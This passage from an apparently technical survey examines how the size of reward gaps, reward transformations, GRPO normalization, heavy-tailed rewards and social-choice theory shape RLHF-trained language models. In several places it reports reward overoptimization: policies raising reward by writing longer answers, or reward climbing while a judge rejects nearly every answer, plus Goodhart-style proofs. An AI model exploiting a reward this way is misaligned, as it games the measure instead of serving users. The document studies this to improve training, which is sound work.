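After one epoch, the increase in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. The negative sign is partly due to the experiment's design, which deliberately includes a perfectly accurate reward with little variance. Each coefficient was probably calculated from only six rewards, since the reported rank correlations are values that six data points can produce.

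Further runs used the smaller Pythia-1B and changed one other part of the setup at a time. The combined measure in the last column is the average of variance and accuracy:

| Setup | Variance and training reward | Variance and ground truth | Combined measure and ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, other fine-tuning data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
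| Pythia-1B, other ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, other normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Variance consistently predicts how fast the policy gains the reward it trains on. It predicts the gain in ground-truth reward much less well, and the 0.83 from the main experiment is the highest of the five values. Adding accuracy improves the prediction a lot in most of the setups, as one would expect if training needs both a reward that moves the policy and a ranking that moves it in the right direction.

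The last row doesn't fit the theory well. For those runs, Razin and colleagues divided each reward by the square root of its average variance within prompts, which makes the average variance 1 for every reward. The lower bound on training time then differs between rewards only through *J*, yet the original variances still predicted which rewards rose fastest. In preliminary tests, multiplying all the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends either. Razin and colleagues suggest that when the variance is low, noise dominates the estimated slopes, and a larger scale amplifies the noise too. Their Adam optimizer may be another reason, because it divides each update by the recent size of the slopes and so largely cancels any constant that multiplies the rewards. In practice, the pattern of gaps across prompts and responses may therefore matter more than their overall size.

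The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of training speed from the effect of changing the optimal policy. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 0.001 has the same effect on its optimal policy as multiplying β by 1,000. A reward gap of 1 between two responses shrinks to 0.001, which at the β of 0.05 that Razin and colleagues used multiplies the odds between them by only about 1.02. The optimal policy is therefore close to the reference on the half of the prompts with scaled-down rewards, and the run resembles training on the other half alone. Changing β had no noticeable effect on the trends, which suggests that speed was the main factor within six epochs.

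A perfectly accurate reward looks better when we measure progress against KL divergence instead of epochs. At the same ground-truth reward, policies trained on the accurate reward had stayed much closer to the reference policy. A developer with a fixed KL budget and plenty of computing time could reasonably prefer the slow, accurate reward.

The evidence about voting rules is indirect. ArmoRM supplies a single ranking, so no rule had to combine conflicting preferences and nobody checked an axiom. The result shows that two rewards with the same ranking can train a small model at different speeds over a few epochs, but not how large the effect would be for rewards fitted to real annotators who disagree.

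#### Raising the variance on purpose

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) base a method on this finding in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*. For each prompt, they adjust the rewards of the sampled responses to maximize the variance, while preserving the average and the order and staying within the same upper and lower limits. Suppose four equally likely responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method changes these to 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, which raises the variance from 0.035 to 0.18.

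The method allows ties, and the first two responses in this example now have the same reward. If every annotator preferred the first to the second, the adjusted reward would violate Pareto optimality. The adjusted reward always has at most three values, so with many responses most of the ranking is lost.

Yang and colleagues report significantly more efficient training than with plain GRPO. GRPO is similar to RLOO but also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of sampled responses, which cancels the overall size of the gaps on a prompt. If this division comes after the adjustment, any benefit must come from the change in the gaps' relative sizes, which moves the second response from exactly average to well above average.

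### The starting policy matters too

The axioms refer only to the annotators' rankings, while the variance also depends on the policy. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the variance in the running example is 0.29. If the reference policy instead gave A and B 0.1% each and C 99.8%, the variance would be 0.005 with the same ballots and rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that training with one reward can be fast from some starting policies and arbitrarily slow from others, while a second reward has the opposite pattern.

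They tested this with four public reward models and several starting policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest ground-truth gain of the four (0.320) for a version of Llama-3.2-1B they had fine-tuned, and the smallest (0.097) for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own reward. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses, and it never led to the largest ground-truth gain in the RLOO runs.

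The choice of algorithm also mattered. With GRPO, the fine-tuned Llama's gains were between 0.274 and 0.290 for all four reward models, too close together to tell which reward model was best.

### When a wrong ranking speeds up training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a problem that the overall variance doesn't capture. A response gains probability in proportion to its current probability as well as its reward, so a common, mediocre response can draw the policy away from a rare, excellent one. They prove, for a single prompt with no KL penalty, that the time the policy can stay stuck on the mediocre response grows without limit as the best response's starting probability shrinks toward zero.

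In one simulation, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and stalls. When Shang and colleagues lower the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. A reward of −0.99 would keep the original ranking and should work almost as well, since a tiny change in the rewards only slightly changes a run of fixed length. The original rewards and the −0.99 version therefore have the same ranking and optimal policy but very different training times.

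An error in the ranking can help for the same reason. Suppose a developer in the running example lowers B's reward from 1.9 to −0.1, leaving A at 2 and C at 0. The new reward ranks C above B, although all five annotators prefer B, so it violates Pareto optimality. But A, the Condorcet winner, now gains on both B and C from the first step, whereas under the original reward it first lost ground to B.

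Shang and colleagues use this idea to refine accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy ignores a ranking error if the rejected response's reward is below the average for the policy's own responses, because such a response will generally lose probability anyway. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, three times per combination, again with ArmoRM as the ground truth. The new measure usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than plain accuracy did. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

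Harm-aware accuracy differs from ordinary accuracy only in leaving some errors uncounted, so any reward that ranks every pair correctly still scores 100%. Both of the perfectly accurate rewards in the Pythia experiment would score the same.

In another experiment, Shang and colleagues compared two rewards that agree on the best answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some cases, only partial credit worked.

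A partial credit of 0.01 keeps the three-level ranking and is close to all-or-nothing, but it would not always have the same effect as all-or-nothing. These runs used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group, so in a group with no fully correct response, 0.01 would have the same effect as 0.5.

### Larger tests of accuracy

Several studies have checked whether a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts how well the trained policy performs. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test that used each of 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. It rose to about 60 with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, provided that they suited the policy.

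Results were much worse when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or was trained on a different set of prompts. In these cases, even reward models at the top of the benchmark often failed to improve the policy. In best-of-16 sampling, which uses only the ranking, benchmark scores and task performance had a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

This contrast is consistent with the idea that PPO depends on something besides the ranking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward gaps. The reward models also ranked responses differently, and the best-of-16 test covered many more reward models than the PPO test. *RewardBench 2* reports only the best checkpoint from a range of training settings for each reward model, which may hide differences in learning speed.

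*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, likewise found that reward models with better benchmark scores didn't reliably lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy gained reward mainly by writing longer responses.

*R-Align* (2026) reports the sharpest divergence. It trained Qwen3-8B with two reward models that write out a judgment before choosing between responses. The two reward models scored about the same on standard benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with one kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, but the average score of the policy trained with the other collapsed.

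However, reward models with equal accuracy can rank pairs differently. Two models that each rank 74% of pairs correctly can disagree on up to 52% of them if they make their mistakes on different pairs. The collapse could therefore come entirely from differences in the ranking. Two rewards are guaranteed to agree on every pair only if both are 100% accurate, which is why the smaller Pythia experiment isolates the gaps better than these larger ones.

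## Reward transformations used in practice

Developers often rescale, bend or cap a reward before they train on it. Most of these changes keep the ranking of the responses to each prompt, so the four axioms that compare rewards can't tell the new reward from the old one. The table applies some common transformations to rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. It uses the earlier reference probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80%, and β = 1:

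| Transformation | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 23% | 26% | 51% |
| Min-max scaling to between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11% | 21% | 68% |
| Standardization to mean 0 and variance 1 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 54% | 25% | 21% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on B | 0.38 | 0.62 | 11% | 23% | 66% |
| Sigmoid, centred on B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 7% | 18% | 75% |
| Clipping at one standard deviation from the mean | 0 | 0.79 | 9% | 27% | 65% |

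The mean and standard deviation here are taken over the reference policy's responses. Only clipping changes the ranking, because it gives A and B the same reward.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the fact that any increasing transformation keeps the ranking, and ask whether some transformations are better than others. To answer this, they first define a goal for training. The model should produce what the reference policy would produce, given that a person judges the response to be good. By Bayes' rule, the target is

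$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta},$$

where the exponent sets how strongly training favours good responses. By the earlier formula for the optimal policy, KL-regularized training on a reward *u* reaches this target when *u* is the logarithm of *p*(good | *x*, *y*).

They call a response good if a person would prefer it to some reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is the logistic function Λ, also called the sigmoid, of the gap between the two rewards. The transformed reward is therefore

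$$u(x,y) = \ln \Lambda\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Far below the reference response's reward, *u* rises almost one for one with *r*. Above it, *u* flattens, and no response's *u* can be more than ln 2 higher than the reference response's. At β = 1, training can therefore at most double a response's odds relative to the reference response.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10 with the raw reward and by 1.01 with the transformed reward. They doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. In the running example, increasing A's reward from 2 to 5 raises its probability from 23% to 86% with raw rewards, but only from 11% to 14% after the transformation.

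Comparisons determine the rewards on each prompt only up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect the gaps between the raw rewards of different responses, but it does change the gaps after a nonlinear function is applied. Subtracting the reference reward first removes the constant. In the experiments, the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw reward when the reference reward wasn't subtracted, and subtracting it without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference.

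The main tests used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model at many values of β, with separate reward models fitted to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For helpfulness, the reference reward was the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses to each prompt. For harmlessness, it came from stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". At every level of KL divergence, the transformed reward led to more wins over the starting model than the raw reward did, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The trained models' responses also contained fewer lists and less advice to consult a professional, both of which the raw rewards had encouraged.

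The result holds at equal divergence, so the transformation does more than weaken the reward. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. The comparisons also don't determine the choice of the 85th percentile as the reference reward. A lower reference would keep the same ranking but flatten the scale at lower rewards, which would train a different policy.

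### Bounded rewards and clipping

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Preference as Reward (PAR), which drops the logarithm and trains on Λ(*r* − *r*_ref). The reward is then the predicted probability that a response beats a reference response, or the average of this probability over several references, so it always lies between 0 and 1. PAR flattens at both very low and very high scores, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower limit and so keeps separating bad responses from worse ones.

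They compared several transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch. The table gives the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended instructions, with an adjustment for length and another language model as the judge:

| Transformation | Ranking within a prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | 0.1% |
| Standardization with a running mean and standard deviation | Kept | 0.03% |
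| Clipping at one standard deviation from the running mean | Ties | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | Kept | 47.6% |
| Min-max scaling with a running minimum and maximum | Kept | 67.0% |
| PAR | Kept | 70.8% |

Five of these six rewards rank the responses to a prompt the same way, yet the win rates range from almost zero to 71%. The near-zero win rates reflect real collapses, in which the reward kept rising while the judge came to reject nearly every answer.

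The min-max scaling row is the most informative. This scaling only subtracts a constant and divides by a range that all prompts share, so it affects the objective in the same way as a larger β. Fu and colleagues also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward and improved the win rate. A better choice of β might therefore have improved the raw reward's results too, so the table doesn't show that PAR's particular shape is necessary. The log-sigmoid's poor results here may also be due to the choice of β, because Wang and colleagues tuned β separately for their transformed rewards.

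PAR's upper limit hardly constrains the optimal policy in these runs, because with a β of 0.005, a reward gap of 1 could still multiply the odds by *e*²⁰⁰. Fu and colleagues instead explain PAR's benefit by its effect on training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. In line with this, PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. PAR also did little to improve a run's best checkpoint, and its main benefit was that later checkpoints stayed good.

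Clipping replaces every reward above a ceiling with the ceiling, and every reward below a floor with the floor. In the running example, the ceiling of 0.79 gives A and B the same reward, which violates majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. B then stays three times as likely as A. A floor of 1 would give B and C the same reward, which would violate Pareto optimality.

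These violations may be worth accepting. If a reward model is unreliable among its highest scores, treating those scores as tied loses little real information. When Fu and colleagues put a fixed ceiling on the reward, a lower ceiling reduced overoptimization. The clipping in their table may have failed because its limits moved with the running mean, which rises as the policy finds higher-scoring responses.

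### One scale for the batch or one for each prompt

Whitening subtracts the mean of all the rewards in a batch and divides by their standard deviation. GRPO does the same for each prompt separately. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that only GRPO adapts the scaling factor to the prompt.

Suppose a batch contains two prompts with the running example's ballots and reference probabilities. One has rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other has rewards of 6, 3 and 0:

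| | Gap A–B, first prompt | Gap A–B, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 1 | 3 |
| Whitened over the batch | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| Standardized for each prompt | 1.87 | 1.87 |

Whitening keeps the second prompt's gaps three times as large as the first's. Whitening also has the same effect as multiplying β by the batch's standard deviation, so the penalty's strength drifts as the policy and its rewards change. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids this drift by measuring the statistics once, on the starting model's responses, and keeping them fixed.

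GRPO samples a group of *G* responses to a prompt and gives response *i* the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

which determines how far training raises or lowers its probability. The division removes the gaps' overall size, but their ratios still matter, with one exception. In a group of two, the better response always gets 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are.

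Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the policies at which this procedure comes to rest. In very large groups, the division amounts to replacing β with β times the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy. They also show that GRPO's usual penalty behaves, at these policies, like the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, so the exponential formula no longer applies. Solving their equations for the running example at β = 1 gives these probabilities for A, B and C:

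| Rewards | KL-regularized optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 23%, 26%, 51% | 22%, 22%, 55% | 52%, 13%, 35% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 17%, 46%, 37% | 22%, 22%, 55% | 22%, 45%, 33% |
| 5, 1, 0 | 86%, 5%, 9% | 22%, 22%, 55% | 54%, 9%, 37% |

With groups of two, only the ranking matters, so every reward that satisfies pairwise majority consistency on these ballots leads to the same model once the developer has fixed β and the reference policy. With large groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter again, and B becomes the favourite in the second row.

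Vojnovic and Yun prove that when a prompt has only two possible responses, large-group GRPO gives the better one a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small its lead in reward. At β = 0.04, which they cite as the default in a popular software library, the bound is 99.8%. GRPO would therefore produce almost the same certainty from a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to a 3 to 2 vote as from one fitted to a 99 to 1 vote.

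*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested whether the division changes where training ends up in practice. For a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, the predicted shift was as large as 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended up within 0.01 of the predictions. That bonus depends on the other answers in the group, so the size of the shift may not be the same for ordinary rewards.

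#### Whether the division helps

When rewards are right-or-wrong, their standard deviation depends only on the success rate *p*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO then maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √*p* instead of the average of *p*. An improvement on a prompt has a weight of 4.6 at a success rate of 5% or 95%, compared with 2 at 50%.

Small gaps between learned rewards may be mostly noise, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges even tiny gaps to order one. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when the reward was a Bradley–Terry-style model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimates that is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.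 *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces models' overconfident predictions of uncertain outcomes to the same division.

Other results favour keeping the division, or find little difference. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), dropping it changed a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy by no more than the choice of random seed did, though the runs lasted only 80 steps. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model produced correctly formatted output 76% of the time with the division and never without it.

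The case against dividing rewards by each prompt's standard deviation seems strongest for disputed prompts. A nearly even vote produces a small Bradley–Terry gap, and the division enlarges it to the size of the gap that a consensus would produce.

### Adding two rewards

Developers who want a model to be both helpful and harmless often fit a reward to each quality and add them. The scales then affect the ranking. Take two answers to a risky question:

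| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Sum with harmlessness × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Cautious answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Multiplying the harmlessness score by 3 does not change how that score ranks the answers, but it reverses how the sum ranks them. At β = 1, training on the original sum multiplies the odds of the detailed answer over the cautious one by 2.7, and training on the rescaled sum divides them by 2.7. The sum's ranking reverses when the factor exceeds 2.

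Suppose one panel of annotators votes on helpfulness and another on harmlessness, and each panel's ballots yield a reward that satisfies all four axioms. The axioms still don't determine how the sum of the two rewards ranks a pair of answers, because rescaling one reward can reverse that ranking. If it does, no choice of β can restore the original ranking, and best-of-*n* sampling, which is unaffected by rescaling when there is only one reward, would pick a different answer. The sum is sure to rank two answers correctly only when both rewards agree about them.

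*Quark Medical Alignment* faces this problem because it adds yes-or-no checks to a reward model's unbounded scores, so it first puts both on a common scale. *GDPO* standardizes each reward within the group before adding them. In the tool-calling experiment, this gave an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary GRPO. But giving every reward the same spread is also a choice about how much each one counts. In a group of the two answers above, each answer would get 1 from one reward and −1 from the other. Both totals would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the conflict.

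Wang and colleagues add log-sigmoid rewards instead. Each term is a log-probability, so if the two judgments are independent given the response, the sum is the log-probability that the response is good in both respects. Suppose one response beats the reference responses 90% of the time on each quality, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. At β = 1, the transformed sum therefore multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the other by 1.8.

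The reference rewards take the place of weights. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes that reward level off sooner, which gives harmlessness more influence on training. In the experiments, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, including in best-of-*n* sampling, where any gain must come from changing how the sum ranks responses. The test counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which suits a method designed for that goal.

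### Rewards with heavy tails

An increasing transformation can also leave the training objective without a maximum. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution. The normalizing constant *Z* is then *e*^(1/(2β²)), which is finite for every positive β. Cubing every reward preserves the ranking, but *e*^(*r*³/β) grows faster than the normal density falls, so *Z* is infinite however large β is, and the formula for the optimal policy no longer defines a policy.

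The cubed reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that its chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than *e*^(−*tx*) for every positive *t*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any *M* and any positive ε, some policy has an average reward above *M* and a KL divergence below ε. That policy's objective is at least *M* − βε. Since *M* can be arbitrarily large, no policy is optimal.

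The proof uses a threshold *t* and a new policy that raises the probability of responses with rewards above *t* to *c*/*t*, for a constant *c*. These responses add at least about *c* to the average reward, but the divergence shrinks to zero as *t* grows. For example, let the original chance of a reward above *t* be *t*⁻³ and set *c* = 10. At *t* = 1,000, the new policy gives these responses 1% of the time, which adds about 15 to the average reward at a divergence of 0.15. At *t* = 1,000,000, the gain is still about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003.

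The title of Kwa and colleagues' paper refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the reward is a light-tailed true value plus a heavy-tailed error, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while their true value stays no better than the reference policy's. If the error is light-tailed too, limiting a policy's divergence from the reference policy limits its average reward. If that error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence improves the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this independence.

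The axioms can't exclude heavy tails. The quantile reward *u* of Gui and colleagues lies between 0 and 1, and replacing it with (1 − *u*)^(−1/3) gives a reward with exactly the *t*⁻³ tail of the example. Both rewards satisfy the same axioms, but the quantile reward has an optimal policy for every positive β, while the transformed reward has none for any positive β.

A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and an optimal policy exists. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over its actual range. They tested two open reward models and found that the tails were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but these were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would produce a divergence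 of 13 for a reward gain of about 0.02.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced heavy tails by applying the increasing transformation sign(*r*)|*r*|^κ to a learned reward *r*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed reward with GRPO, setting κ to 1, 6, 8 or 10, and scored the results with a stronger reward model that played no part in training. When κ was above 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

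This experiment changes ordinary rewards as well as the tails. At κ = 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256, while 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.004 and −0.004, so most ordinary responses end up with almost equal rewards. The collapse may be due as much to the loss of these distinctions as to the rare extreme rewards. Overoptimization doesn't require heavy tails, since Fu and colleagues saw it with an untransformed reward.

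As a remedy, the same paper replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily. Under a limit on this divergence, and apart from a degenerate case, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\{r(y)-t,\,0\}^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the limit determines the threshold *t*. At α = 2, a response's weight grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold instead of exponentially. The average reward then stays finite even for the cubed normal rewards, and in the experiments higher orders kept the training reward and the stronger model's score closer together. The gaps still determine the policy, through a different formula.

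Bounding the reward is a simpler remedy, but Kwa and colleagues warn that the bounded reward may not match the intended goal. Stock trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed, and an agent trained on clipped profits would have no incentive to account for huge losses.

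## Preference strength and the welfare at stake

For a single person, there is largely a right answer to how large the gaps between rewards should be, because the ratios between her gaps determine which gambles she would accept. For a group, the developer also has to decide how one person's gaps compare with another's, and economists have argued since the 1930s about whether such comparisons are meaningful.

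### One person's gaps

For a given prompt, a policy assigns a probability to each response, so it is a lottery over responses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They assumed that a person can compare any two lotteries and that her preferences are transitive and continuous. They also assumed independence, meaning that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Under these assumptions, her preferences rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

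This gives a way to measure gaps. Take someone who ranks the responses A, B, C, and offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. At some value of *p* she is indifferent, and her utility for B must then lie a fraction *p* of the way from C up to A:

| Rewards for A, B, C | Indifferent when the chance of A is |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 50% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 95% |
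| 5, 1, 0 | 20% |
| 8, 1, 0 | 12.5% |

All four rewards pass the same axioms, but at most one of them describes any given person.

The gambles don't determine the common factor. A developer with a fixed KL budget doesn't need it, but with a fixed β it does matter. Annotators' preferences can't determine it even then, because the KL penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward model, and annotators don't compare those errors when they choose between responses.

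### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to groups. Suppose each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the theory's assumptions, and so do the group's. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If the group also follows every unanimous preference between lotteries, the sum needs no negative weights, although some people may get a weight of zero.

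The Pareto axiom for rewards concerns single responses. Harsanyi's condition concerns lotteries, and it restricts the gaps. Return to the five annotators and give each a utility of 1 for their favourite response and 0 for their least favourite. Suppose the middle response is worth 0.5 to everyone:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three who want thoroughness | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two who want brevity | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

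One policy always answers B, and another answers A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time. For the annotators who want thoroughness, the first policy is worth 0.5 and the second 0.3. For those who want brevity, the values are 1 and 0.35. All five annotators therefore prefer the first policy. But rewards of 5, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give the first policy an average of 1 and the second an average of 1.5. A reward that passes all four axioms for responses can therefore favour a policy that every annotator likes less.

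With these utilities, any weighted sum with nonnegative weights makes the gap between A and B at most as large as the gap between B and C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 make the two gaps equal, which is possible only if the two annotators who want brevity get zero weight.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If all five annotators count equally, B has the highest total, 3.5 against 3 for A. A's total is higher only if each annotator who wants thoroughness counts more than 4/3 times as much as each one who wants brevity.

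Some philosophers and economists deny that a group's preferences should satisfy independence. Diamond argued in 1967 that a group may prefer tossing a coin between two people's favourites to always choosing the same one, because the coin gives both people a chance. An average reward can't represent this preference, because the average for a coin toss between A and B always lies between the rewards for A and B.

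### The same votes with opposite verdicts

The ballots don't reveal how much B is worth to the three annotators who rank it second. Keep everyone's weight equal and change only that number:

| Value of B to the three who rank it second | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 4.7 | 1 |

The two populations cast identical ballots, but A is better for the first and B for the second. The better option changes when B's value to those three crosses one-third, the point at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a one-in-three chance of A with C otherwise.

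Even when people's choices are noisy, the share of votes a response wins doesn't show how much better or worse it is on average. Suppose each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, and consider two populations choosing between responses *y* and *z*. In the first, 70% prefer *y* by a utility gap of 1 and 30% prefer *z* by 10. In the second, everyone prefers *y* by 0.047. Both populations choose *y* 51.2% of the time, however many votes the developer collects, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives *y* the same small lead in each. But in the first population, *z* is better by 2.3 on average.

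The first population comes from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025). A preference of strength 10 affects a vote only slightly more than one of strength 5, because the logistic function is almost flat at those values. Halpern and colleagues note that the same ambiguity arises with any nonlinear link function.

Aouad and colleagues also find that the standard fit can discount the strongest preferences. When the rewards are linear and the differences between responses' features follow a normal distribution, the fitted parameter vector points in the direction of a weighted average of the annotators' own vectors. Annotators whose choices vary more get larger weights, and someone who feels so strongly that they always answer the same way gets almost no weight.

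One proposed method fits only the direction of each vote. It recovers the ranking by average utility if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. In simulations with artificial personas based on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. For linear utilities, the method recovers the direction of the average parameter vector but not its length, so it also leaves the overall scale open. The symmetry assumption rules out the example above, where a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

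### Comparing strengths between people

Sen (1970), in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, classified information about welfare by two questions: how finely can we measure each person's utility, and how far can we compare it with anyone else's? Each class corresponds to the transformations that leave the information unchanged:

| Information | Allowed transformation | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
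| Ordinal, not comparable | A separate increasing function for each person | Each person's ranking |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | One increasing function for everyone | Who is worst off |
| Cardinal, not comparable | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Ratios of one person's gaps |
| Cardinal, comparable units | One multiplier for everyone, separate constants | Adding up gains and losses |
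| Cardinal, fully comparable | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Levels as well as sums |

Ballots belong in the first row, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles reach the third. Adding up utilities requires at least the fourth.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every profile into a collective ranking while respecting unanimity, ranking each pair without regard to the other options and avoiding a dictator. Sen showed that the theorem still holds when the rule may use each person's cardinal utilities but can't compare them between people, so moving from the first row to the third doesn't remove the impossibility.

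Ordinalists argue that nothing could justify the step to the fourth row. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) argued that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, because any choices we observe are consistent with many different comparisons of their satisfaction. He concluded that such comparisons are value judgments rather than science. Arrow went further in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) and held that these comparisons have no meaning.

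Giving everyone a range from 0 to 1, as in the example, doesn't answer the ordinalists. It assumes that an annotator who hardly cares which response wins cares as much as one for whom the answer is vital. Using gambles creates another problem, which Sen and later Weymark raised against Harsanyi. Someone who prefers B to a 90% chance of A may value B almost as highly as A, or may just dislike taking risks. Utilities inferred from gambles predict her choices between lotteries but may not measure how well off each response makes her.

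Harsanyi replied that people constantly compare one another's welfare by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. He thought these comparisons were judgments about facts, though people can get them wrong. Sen replied that rough comparisons often suffice. In the example, B has the higher total unless the annotators who want thoroughness get over a third more weight than the others. Anyone confident that the true ratio of the weights lies between 0.5 and 1.25 can favour B without knowing it exactly.

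An ordinalist can advise a committee to consider only rankings, but KL-regularized training also needs the size of the gaps between rewards. Whether the developer takes these gaps from vote shares or from a penalty on large rewards, the result trades some people's preferences off against others'. This happens even if the developer declines to compare the strength of people's preferences, although they may then be unaware of it.

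### Trade-offs between prompts

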